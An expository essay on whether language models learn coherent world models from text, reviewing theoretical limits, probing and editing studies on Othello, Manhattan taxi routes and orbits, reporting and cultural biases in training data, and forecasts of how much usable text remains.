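Bender and Koller apply the same reasoning to programming, arguing that a model trained only on the text of Java programs could not learn what a program does when it runs. They acknowledge, however, that public code includes unit tests, which check whether a piece of code gives the expected result and so connect code with its effects. Ordinary language has a similar connection to the world, because people are more likely to make true claims than false ones.

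Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could get from such statements. They gave an imaginary learner more help than any text provides. It can choose two expressions and a context, and it always gets a correct answer about whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The learner must assign each expression a representation that another program can use to tell whether two expressions have the same value in any context.

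They proved that this is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each equals the target, and stops at the first yes. It then represents the target by that string's position in the order, so "4", "2+2" and "1+3" all receive the same number. The learner gets every equality right without ever having been shown four objects.

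The second theorem concerns expressions whose value depends on context. The proof uses a family of languages, each with its own secret number M, which may be infinite. Programs in each language check whether some other number n is smaller than M. Suppose the learner tries n = 10, then a thousand, then a million, and the answer is always "true". M could still be either infinite or a million and one. The learner has to stop asking at some point, and whatever it concludes by then will be wrong for some language in the family.

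This strict standard requires the learner to be right in every context, where context means only the surrounding text, not the state of an outside world. Merrill and colleagues write that they "do not prove anything about natural languages", though they expect these to be harder still. They also note that the problem becomes easy if the numbers have a limit. If M were at most a million, a learner could find it with about twenty questions by repeatedly halving the range.

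The second theorem is a weak obstacle to learning a working model, which only has to be good enough. A learner that failed only on numbers larger than any it had seen would still be very useful. A person who could only try one number after another would be no better off. The theorem does show that evidence alone can't select one rule from the infinitely many that fit it, so a learner needs some prior preference, such as one for simpler rules.

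### Relations between concepts and traces of events

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, a view known as conceptual role theory. They reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the objects it refers to. For example, people can tell that stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, and stamps that ants make from scent would all be postage stamps, though they have never seen one and could not have listed them in advance. They know that a stamp is something one pays for and attaches to a letter to get it delivered. Text is full of information about how concepts such as stamps, payment and delivery are related.

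They agree that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut, but they consider a coconut's appearance only one part of the concept, and the octopus might have other parts. They also cite a 2021 study by Patel and Pavlick as evidence that an LLM can match its concepts to a simple environment after seeing a few examples that link other words to it. If this holds more widely, an octopus that had learned the relations would need only a few labelled objects to identify many of the others.

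Piantadosi and Hill's argument that text can reveal these relations is close to Sutskever's. Gravity produces the moon's movements, so people can build a theory of gravity by measuring those movements. Similarly, human concepts produce text, so a learner might infer the concepts from the text. Piantadosi and Hill point to a 1980 result by Packard and colleagues, who showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with several dimensions from a record of just one. Because this works only sometimes, the result doesn't show that it would work for human text, which they treat as an empirical question.

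Another reply is that an LLM's words can refer to things in the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community that has long used the name. When an LLM trained on that community's text uses the name, it may refer to the galaxy too. If so, "Burundi" in an LLM's output refers to Burundi, but the LLM could still be wrong about which side of Rwanda the country is on.

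*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that text is a partial, indirect record of what happens as people and other agents act on their surroundings. The paper's example, "He dropped the glass, and it shattered", records a change from an intact glass in someone's hand to a broken one on the floor. The sentence doesn't specify how large the glass was or how hard the floor was. Since many situations fit the same words, the paper argues that more text may not be enough to determine which one is behind them. It accepts that LLMs represent some hidden states, but nothing in the training objective requires these representations to change in the way the world does.

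To illustrate this, they invented a two-player number game and had an LLM turn a description of its rules into a working simulator. A small reinforcement learning program then played 30,000 practice games in the simulator. Three LLMs (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) won only about 11 per cent of their games against this program. All three were already old when the paper appeared and had no practice at the game, so the result is weak evidence about what a model can learn from text. The simulator is better evidence, since it shows that an LLM could extract the game's dynamics from a written description.

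Modelling what a text is about helps much more with predicting it when the text keeps reporting the results of actions. Zhu notes that if a text alternates between actions and observations, next-token prediction trains a network both to choose actions and to predict their results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how well networks predict results in several text-based environments, including a household game in which a player types commands and reads what happens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the game's response exactly in 65 per cent of cases, and in 77 per cent after seeing three examples. A far smaller network, with seven billion parameters, reached 99.9 per cent after training on 40,000 recorded games.

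The scoring marked correct predictions as wrong if they were worded differently, so it probably understates how much the larger models had learned in pretraining. GPT-5's score rose from 35 to 67 per cent with three examples, which is hard to explain unless wording caused some of its errors. The small network also received a full description of the house at the start, so less of the state was hidden from it than in ordinary text. In an online shopping environment, where far more can happen, the small network reached only 79 per cent.

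### How much a low loss guarantees

Vafa and colleagues used a disk-dropping game to show that a model can predict almost perfectly without being coherent, though perfect prediction would guarantee coherence. A low loss guarantees less about subjects that the text rarely mentions.

The average divergence weights the divergence in each context by how often that context occurs. So if a model's loss is ε bits per token above the entropy, its average excess on a kind of token that makes up a fraction f of the text is at most ε/f. Suppose a model of the lamp text has ε = 0.001. If one token in 100 is a report, the model's average excess on reports is at most 0.1 bit, so it gives the correct word an average probability of at least 93 per cent. It must be tracking the lamp quite well. If only one token in 10,000 were a report, the same loss would allow an average excess of 10 bits on reports. Guessing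 adds only 1 bit, so the model could ignore the switch altogether.

Developers can't calculate ε for human text, because nobody knows the text's entropy. They can compare two models' losses, but they can't tell how much of the remaining loss comes from facts the model has missed and how much comes from writers' free choices.

Even zero divergence guarantees nothing about the model's predictions for texts that never occur. Zhu similarly warns that standard pretraining does not ensure reliable predictions when someone intervenes in an unfamiliar way. If nobody in the training text walks slowly with a half-empty cup, the loss does not constrain what the model predicts for that case.

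## What have experiments found inside trained models?

Researchers have looked inside trained networks because a low loss does not show how a network makes its predictions. They usually choose a small world, such as a board game, a street grid or a planet's orbit, so that they can calculate its true state at every moment and compare it with what the network represents.

### A board recovered from lists of moves

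Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs change colour. The network, Othello-GPT, received only the list of squares the players chose, each written as one of 60 arbitrary tokens. It got no information about the board's shape, the colours or the rules.

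One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games. The random-game version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained a further version without any of the games that begin with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

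They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a given fact from a network's internal activity, to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Probes that could only take weighted sums were wrong for at least 20 per cent of squares. Slightly more complicated probes with one hidden layer were wrong for only 1.7 per cent when reading from the best point in the network. A complicated probe might work out the board by itself, so they also tried the same kind of probe on an untrained network, where it was wrong for about 26 per cent. Most of the information must therefore have come from the network's training.

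To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, researchers edited it. For example, they adjusted the network's internal activity until the probe read a white disc as black, let the network finish its calculation, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors with the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce.

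Othello-GPT therefore does well on coverage, and it uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. Li and colleagues changed the network rather than the world it was modelling, so their edits do not show that it would pass the test of response to intervention.

### Mine, yours and many local rules

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why weighted sums had done so badly. The network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white, and weighted sums could read the board accurately in those terms. A disc is white if it is "mine" on white's turn or "yours" on black's turn, and no weighted sum of whose disc it is and whose turn it is can compute that. The odd and even switch presses in the lamp example pose the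 same problem. A probe may therefore fail even though the network has recorded the information, because the researchers looked for it in the wrong form.

The network may still compute its board piecemeal. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues, who found computations in an Othello network that looked like a "bag of heuristics" and not a coherent world model. A person needs one rule about trapped discs for the whole board, whereas a network might have hundreds of local ones, such as "if somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, change the owner of B4". With enough local rules it would get almost every board right, but what it had learned about one row would not help it with another.

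Vafa, Chang and colleagues also trained several Othello networks further to output the whole board. Their predicted boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves that followed from them were often exactly right. The original training had rewarded only legal moves, so the networks had learned enough of the board to work out which moves were legal.

### Places and dates in language models

Othello-GPT knew nothing except Othello. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map inside Llama-2, a family of LLMs from Meta with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the names of places, historical figures and artworks through the models and recorded the internal activity at the last token of each name. They then looked for weights W that would turn this activity A into the correct coordinates or dates Y, by minimising

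‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in its training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark found that these simple probes could locate places that were not in their training examples, that larger models gave better results, and that more complicated probes improved the results only slightly.

This is good evidence of coverage, since Llama-2 had learned only from text. But the names of neighbouring towns often appear together, so even simple word counts can give a rough map. A probe can also find information that the model does not use. For example, Burundi's latitude may be readable from a model's internal activity even if the model does not use it when asked which country is south of Rwanda.

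As with Othello, editing the model's internal activity is a better test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. So the model was using a geographical fact as a step towards its answer, but the experiment doesn't show whether all its geographical facts fit together into one map.

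### Do different networks converge?

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that if a network's internal map reflects the world and not the quirks of one dataset, networks trained on different kinds of data should arrive at similar maps. They expected good models of images and good models of text to organise things in increasingly similar ways, because a photograph and its caption both record the same scene.

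"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested whether image networks and language models represent the same things in similar ways. The researchers gave photographs to image networks and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they listed its nearest neighbours in each network's internal space and measured how much the lists overlapped. The better the language model, the more its lists overlapped with those from image networks. But the highest score was about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical lists, and the researchers left open whether the gap was mostly noise or a real difference.

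Later tests have given mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues translated between different text models' representations without matched examples. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. They reported recovering the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar board features. Neither result is much evidence about images, because all the models in each study had learned from the same kind of data.

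In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić compared image and language networks and found that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent similarity in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but the similarity in which items are close neighbours remained. For example, an image network and a language model might both place dogs near wolves but differ in how far they place dogs from boats.

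The evidence therefore gives some support to a weaker form of the convergence hypothesis than the one originally proposed. Even strong convergence would not show that the shared representation was correct. People choose both what to photograph and what to write in the caption, so two networks could learn the same bias.

### A false map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied their definition of coherence to taxi routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They took pick-up and drop-off points from the city's records and generated routes between them. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the distances (to simulate varying traffic), and a third on routes that wandered at random.

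All three networks performed very well by the usual standards. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible, even though those pairs of start and destination were not in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues then measured two kinds of incoherence. To test compression, they took two routes that led to the same state, meaning the same intersection with the same destination still ahead, and checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after both. They counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent. This test is strict, because a pair of routes fails on a single discrepancy. To test distinction, they took two routes that led to different states, looked at the continuations that were possible from only one of those states, and checked how many of these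 the network allowed after the route to that state but not after the other route.

The detour columns in the table come from another test. At each step, a randomly chosen legal turn had a fixed chance of replacing the network's choice, and the network had to find its way from there.

| Training routes | Intersection found by a probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per step | Valid routes, 10% chance per step |
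|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, varied distances | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Finding a fact inside a network is not enough to show that the network has an accurate model of the world. Probes that took a weighted sum of a network's internal values could locate the taxi more than 90 per cent of the time in all three networks, yet the networks' predictions of what came next often depended on the route the taxi had taken to get there.

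To see what map the networks had learned, Vafa and colleagues generated 6,400 routes with the third network and drew the street map that best fitted them, adding false streets only when a route required one. The map had streets that crossed over others like flyovers, and streets labelled north-west that ran east. The researchers then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional random errors could not explain the network's false map.

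The fall from 99 to 69 per cent suggests that a single forced detour was usually enough to make the first network fail. As a rough calculation, the shortest-route training data averages about 40 tokens per route, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of routes would contain at least one, and about a third of routes failed.

The first network's low distinction score may partly reflect its training data, which contained only the shortest routes and so never showed a taxi recovering from a wrong turn. When the network gave a legal but pointless turn almost no probability, it was predicting that data correctly. The compression failures are harder to attribute to the data, though their practical importance varies. The third network failed half of the compression tests, but 74 per cent of its routes were valid even with a 75 per cent chance of a detour at each step.

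Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. The version trained on random games scored well on both measures and kept making legal moves after forced detours. The version trained on championship games scored badly and failed at the first detour. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain less evidence about the rules than random games do. The internet also mostly records people acting sensibly, so a network may have little evidence about what happens when they don't.

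### Orbits without gravity

The orbit study of Vafa, Chang and colleagues tests whether good prediction leads to the law that produced the data. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers things Kepler's ellipses do not, such as tides and falling stones.

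Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) to output the force on each planet, using only 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system as examples. A network that already represented masses and distances should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly.

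Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

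They also fine-tuned the network on 100 small artificial tasks, each with an answer that was a simple function of the true state. The network often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in almost the same state. This is a failure of coherence, and it also affects use, because what the network had learned about orbits did not help it answer new questions about them. But fine-tuning can only show that the information was not readily available. Some of it may have been present in a form that the new training did not pick up.

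Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. Two neighbouring intervals therefore started out as unrelated as "coffee" and "vote", and the network had to learn that they were close together. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues read the trained network's internal positions for a circular orbit, they got four fuzzy clouds instead of a circle. Because gravity depends on distance, the network could not calculate it accurately from such imprecise positions.

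The researchers then trained new transformers on simplified orbits, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates and adding noise to the past positions to keep small errors from building up. With 100 past positions, the network encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while with only two, the reverse was true.

A standard approximation for moving bodies helps to explain the difference:

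rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + a(rₜ)Δt²

Here rₜ is the planet's position at step t, Δt is the time between steps, and a(rₜ) is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A network given only two positions has to learn the acceleration to improve on that straight-line prediction, but one given a long stretch of the orbit can instead fit an ellipse and follow it.

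The network that encoded Kepler's ellipse also made more accurate long-range predictions than the one that encoded Newton's force, because the ellipse was less sensitive to noise. Training on orbits alone would therefore favour the ellipse. Adding data on tides and falling stones would make force more useful to learn, although the study did not test this.

The reply does not overturn the original finding. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning tests, and their probes show that the network encoded the force but not that it could apply it to a new task. They also chose two past positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, which a researcher looking for an unknown law would not know.

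### Text worlds and training for coherence

Networks can do better when their training data records actions and results. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a small network that learned to predict a household game's responses almost perfectly. To check whether its predictions stayed consistent over whole games, they had LLM-based agents play inside the network as if it were the game, then replayed the same actions in the actual game. Averaged over seven agents, the replayed actions succeeded 96 per cent as often as the agents did when playing the actual game directly. The figure was 91 per cent for a game of simple science experiments and 92 per cent for a text adventure.

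In an online shopping environment, the figure was only 67 per cent. The network had to generate search results itself, and they differed from the products the actual shop returned. When the researchers gave it the real search results at the start, the figure for one agent rose from 56 per cent to nearly 100. Missing information caused much of this failure, since general knowledge of shopping doesn't reveal what a particular shop has in stock.

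In the science game, as with the taxis, a network learned more about the world from varied behaviour than from one competent way of acting. A network trained only on a strong agent's games was unreliable when a weaker agent made odd moves inside it, scoring 49 per cent. Training on the same number of games from four different agents raised the score to 81 per cent.

These networks also passed a modest version of the fourth test, use in action. Buying the wrong product ended the shopping task, so agents could first use the network to predict the result of a purchase. With up to four checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 61 to 65 per cent and GPT-5's from 51 to 54. Allowing 50 checks helped both models less.

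Another approach is to change the training objective. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained models to predict several tokens ahead instead of one. Two routes to the same place usually continue the same way, so this should make a model's internal representations of them more similar. On street networks with 100 intersections, the average similarity between such representations rose from 0.22 with ordinary training to 0.32 with four-token prediction. Unrelated representations scored close to 0, and a score of 1 would mean that two representations pointed in the same direction.

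The method also taught false shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues trained a tiny network on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. Because C and D both lead to E, predicting two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D, although neither route contains that step. To prevent this, they added one penalty for predicting a future internal state that differed from the one the network later reached, and another that tied the prediction to the token for that step. The similarity rose to 0.38, and they report fewer illegal shortcuts and better recovery from disturbances, including on Manhattan taxi routes.

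### From small networks to frontier models

It is unclear how much these results apply to frontier models, the most capable LLMs of the day. The taxi and orbit networks each learned from a single kind of sequence, but a frontier model's training data includes descriptions of Manhattan's streets, Newton's law of gravity and thousands of worked examples. Frontier models can write down the law, so the orbit network's failure is not evidence that they lack it.

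Much everyday knowledge, however, has never been written down as a law. A model has to infer how a full cup behaves in a crowded room from many partial descriptions, much as the taxi network had to infer streets from routes. It also learns from the same kind of loss, which rewards only the distinctions that help predict the data.

Vafa and colleagues found some direct evidence of incoherence in LLMs, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed everyone's place. But when two different sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which statements could come next. Its compression score, which measures this kind of consistency, was 0.21, and the best of the eight LLMs scored 0.53. These results are dated, since GPT-4 came out in 2023 and more recent models usually write out their reasoning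 before they answer. Three people can sit in three seats in only six ways, so a model could list all six and cross out those that don't fit the statements. Its answers would then be coherent even if its internal representation was no better than GPT-4's.

The successes are no easier to generalise than the failures. In Othello, the moves determine the board, and 20 million random games cover the rules far more evenly than the internet covers human life. An LLM could track an Othello board perfectly and still make mistakes about which characters in a story know that the cup is full.

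Researchers could learn more about this by applying the coherence measures to current frontier models. Compression and distinction use a model's outputs, not its internal activity, so outsiders could apply them to a commercial chatbot. But the measures also require a complete list of the world's states and what can follow from each. Researchers can write such a list for a seating puzzle or a street grid, but not for a room full of guests.

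## What do stored records leave out or distort?

Internet-scale data has gaps, as the taxi networks' shortest routes did, and it also contains a lot of misleading text. A larger collection would help if a fact is merely rare, because it would contain more examples. It would have the same fault if nobody writes the fact down, or if nearly everyone writes about it in the same lopsided way.

### Murders, breaths and yellow bananas

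People rarely write what their readers already know, so how often they write about something doesn't match how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called this mismatch "reporting bias" in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. They measured it in the trillion-word Google collection that Halevy, Norvig and Pereira had cited. The word "murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. "Inhaled" was almost six times as common as "exhaled", and "was late" was fifteen times as common as "was on time".

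Gordon and Van Durme also compared mentions of crashes with the number of crashes in the United States in 2006. The last column of the table gives the ratio, which is only a rough guide because the text also covers other years and countries.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
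| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

Next-token prediction trains a model to match its training text, including its distortions. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that a model's word probabilities would equal the probabilities of events only if the text consisted entirely of faithful reports and each kind of event appeared in it as often as it happens. Even if a model had the lowest possible loss, its word probabilities would therefore be a poor forecast of plane crashes.

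The model may still have better information, because obvious facts often appear indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme suggested looking for sentences that take such facts for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "The tree had no branches" would hardly be worth writing if most trees had none.

Large networks seem to pick up some of these clues by themselves. "Green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, and RoBERTa, a small early language model, ranked green as the most likely colour for most bananas. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested larger text-only models on 198 objects that each have one typical colour (*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, 2022). Simple word counts gave the right colour 44 per cent of the time, and the small models did no better. After seeing five examples, the largest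 version of GPT-3 was right 82 per cent of the time, and the largest version of Google's PaLM 81 per cent. Their answers also matched human judgements more closely than they matched the word counts.

Colours may be an easy case. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models readily distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as a laptop buying a teacher, but are less reliable at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Impossible events hardly appear in text, whereas people write about unlikely ones because they are unusual. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that word frequency still misleads later models, which make more mistakes in judging whether one statement follows from another when the frequencies point to the wrong answer.

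Pictures don't solve the problem if their captions have the same bias. Someone who posts a photograph of a cat and a dog is unlikely to write that the cat is to the left of the dog, or that there are no parrots. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that only about 0.1 per cent of the captions in LAION, a collection of two billion captioned images, describe where things are in relation to each other, and that about the same share mention what is absent.

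CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, scored between 26 and 31 per cent when choosing among "on", "under", "left of" and "right of". Guessing would score 25. On captions containing "not", they scored about 12 per cent, well below chance, because they tended to ignore the word. Larger models, more captions and captions translated from other languages made little difference to either skill.

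Asking people for the missing information worked better. When Kamath and colleagues gave people 100 photographs and ordinary instructions, two captions mentioned something absent and two mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for such details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. The best commercial models in the study, which date from 2024, also did far better than CLIP. OpenAI's o1 scored 98 per cent on questions about position, but only 65 per cent on negation. OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, so the reason is unknown, but the result shows that reporting bias does not set a fixed limit on what models can learn.

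### Skills that leave no text

The people writing captions could say where the cat was if asked, but some knowledge is harder to extract. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced waiter can get a tray through a crowd, but her explanation would leave out most of what her hands and eyes are doing. Office staff may also know which deadlines are real, whose approval matters and when a manager's "fine" means no, without ever having put it into words.

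Gordon and Van Durme suggest that some knowledge needed for understanding is never stated in text, because people are born with it or learn it before they can speak. One of their examples is that nobody can grab something out of reach. This hypothesis would be hard to test by counting words, since thousands of stories may imply a fact that nobody states.

Knowledge that people can't explain may still leave traces in what they produce. Most English speakers can't state the rules for ordering adjectives, but they write "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", and language models have learned to do the same. Models might also learn a programmer's sense of good design from public code, but a waiter's route through a crowd leaves no text to learn from. The difficulty for a learner is therefore the lack of records of what skilled people did, rather than those people's inability to explain it.

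Video of people at work, drafts with their corrections, and recordings of how people use their computers would help with this gap, which more text of the usual kind would not fill. Through reinforcement learning, a system can also acquire a skill that nobody has described to it by practising the task. But it could learn what "fine" means in one particular office only if somebody recorded that office or let the system work there.

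### Whose lives get recorded

People who rarely write online contribute little to the record. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) cites a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people had no internet access. Other estimates for 2023 are lower, but still above two billion. The record is also uneven within countries, since a consultant's working day produces far more public text than a cleaner's.

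Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. To test whether LLMs resemble people from these societies more than people from elsewhere, Atari and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as family, religion, trust and politics. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers tended to resemble GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations that had a measure of cultural distance.

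This shows that GPT's default point of view was Western, but not that it lacked information about Ethiopia. Nobody had asked it to answer as an Ethiopian, and a well-read Dutch person answering for herself would have produced a similar result. Another test in the paper comes closer to measuring knowledge. GPT had to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It favoured personal characteristics, as people in WEIRD societies do, whereas people elsewhere more often mention their relatives and social roles. Most people do not live in WEIRD societies, so this was a poor description of the average person. Post-training may have contributed to the bias, because the people who rate a model's answers also come from particular cultures.

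Later studies have found that using more languages does not remove the bias. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with survey data, and concluded that a model fluent in a language does not necessarily represent its speakers' values well. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked a multilingual model moral questions in several languages. Its answers changed with the language, but they still matched surveys from WEIRD countries best.

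A larger crawl of the same web would mostly add text from people who already write a lot. Better selection could give more weight to existing pages from Ethiopia or Kyrgyzstan. For people who have written almost nothing, developers would need other data, such as local radio, interviews and surveys in which people answer for themselves.

### Private and institutional records

Much of the ordinary life missing from the public web is already in digital form. People arrange dinners and quarrel by text message, hospitals keep notes on how illnesses progress, and companies store the emails that show why a project failed. Public accounts of the same events tend to be shorter and more flattering.

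Researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimate that instant-messaging apps hold around a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion), and that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about the same. But in *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) doubt that developers will use private messages on a large scale, because there are legal problems and competing companies control the messages. Training on them would also be a serious violation of privacy.

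Private messages would also have reporting bias, since people text their friends when they are running late but not when they are on time. But they would show much more of how people deal with each other without an audience. This data exists, and the main obstacles to using it are consent and law. An organisation can partly get around these by giving a model access to its own files while the model works for it, but other users' models learn nothing from this.

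### Falsehood, fiction and old news

Public text also contains mistakes, lies, advertisements and novels. Gordon and Van Durme used a program called Knext to extract general claims from a large collection of text. It found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. The more common claim was right here, but repetition is a weak guide to truth. In an earlier evaluation of Knext, people gave higher ratings to claims it had found at least twice than to those it had found only once, but further repetition made little difference. Advertisers and propagandists also repeat themselves on purpose.

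Keeping track of who is speaking can help a network predict text, since claims that are likely on a flat-earth forum are unlikely in an astronomy textbook. Falsehoods in the training data need not spoil the network's model of the world, as long as it can distinguish between kinds of document. Fiction can even improve the model, because a novelist who invents every character may still describe jealousy and table manners accurately. The risk of error is greatest when a question gives no clue about the kind of text it comes from, or when a false claim is common in every kind.

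Selecting data more carefully helps with this more than collecting more of it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without making their models noticeably worse. But their working definition counts data as high-quality if it improves a model's performance, whether or not it is true. A filter of this kind could keep a well-written lie and throw out a clumsy but accurate eyewitness report.

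Even records that were accurate when written become misleading as the world changes. Gordon and Van Durme wrote their paper while Barack Obama was president, and they noted how many sentences still referred to George Bush as the president. A fact that was true for years appears in far more text than one that became true last week. Adding more old text makes this worse. Dates help, because a model can learn that a sentence from 2005 describes 2005.

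Search fills many of the gaps in stored records. A model that looks up the current president does not need the answer stored in its parameters. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), developers will have less reason to collect data that a search can find if models become better at using search tools. However, search only helps with facts that somebody has published and that the model searches for. A model might look up a train timetable but not whether guests still shake hands. Web pages also disappear. Estimates of how many web links stop working each year range from 2 to 16 per cent, according to Villalobos and colleagues.

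### How much text is left

So far, developers have had a larger collection for each new generation of models. To estimate how long this can continue, Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they reached a median estimate of 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

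They then lowered the total to account for quality and raised it to account for training on the same text several times. The result was equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens of usable human text, roughly eight times what Qwen reported using in 2025. Training datasets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If that continued, within the limits of computing power, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Their estimate shifts to 2027 if developers train smaller models on several times more text than usual, which many do because smaller models are cheaper to run.

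Forecasts of when text will run out have changed a good deal. *Will we run out of ML data?*, an earlier forecast from the same institute, predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The researchers pushed the date back after others found that carefully filtered web pages can be better for training than collections of books and papers, and that models can learn from the same text more than once. In 2025 Epoch AI moved the date earlier again, saying that general-purpose public text could plausibly run out before 2027, but it expected images, video and synthetic text to give developers enough data overall until 2030.

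Paying people to write more would be impractical on this scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Video is plentiful, but its size in tokens depends on the method of counting. Their estimate of 1,350 trillion tokens treats one second of video as equal to about 30 tokens of text, which is a small number if that second shows, for example, a cup tipping over and three people jumping back.

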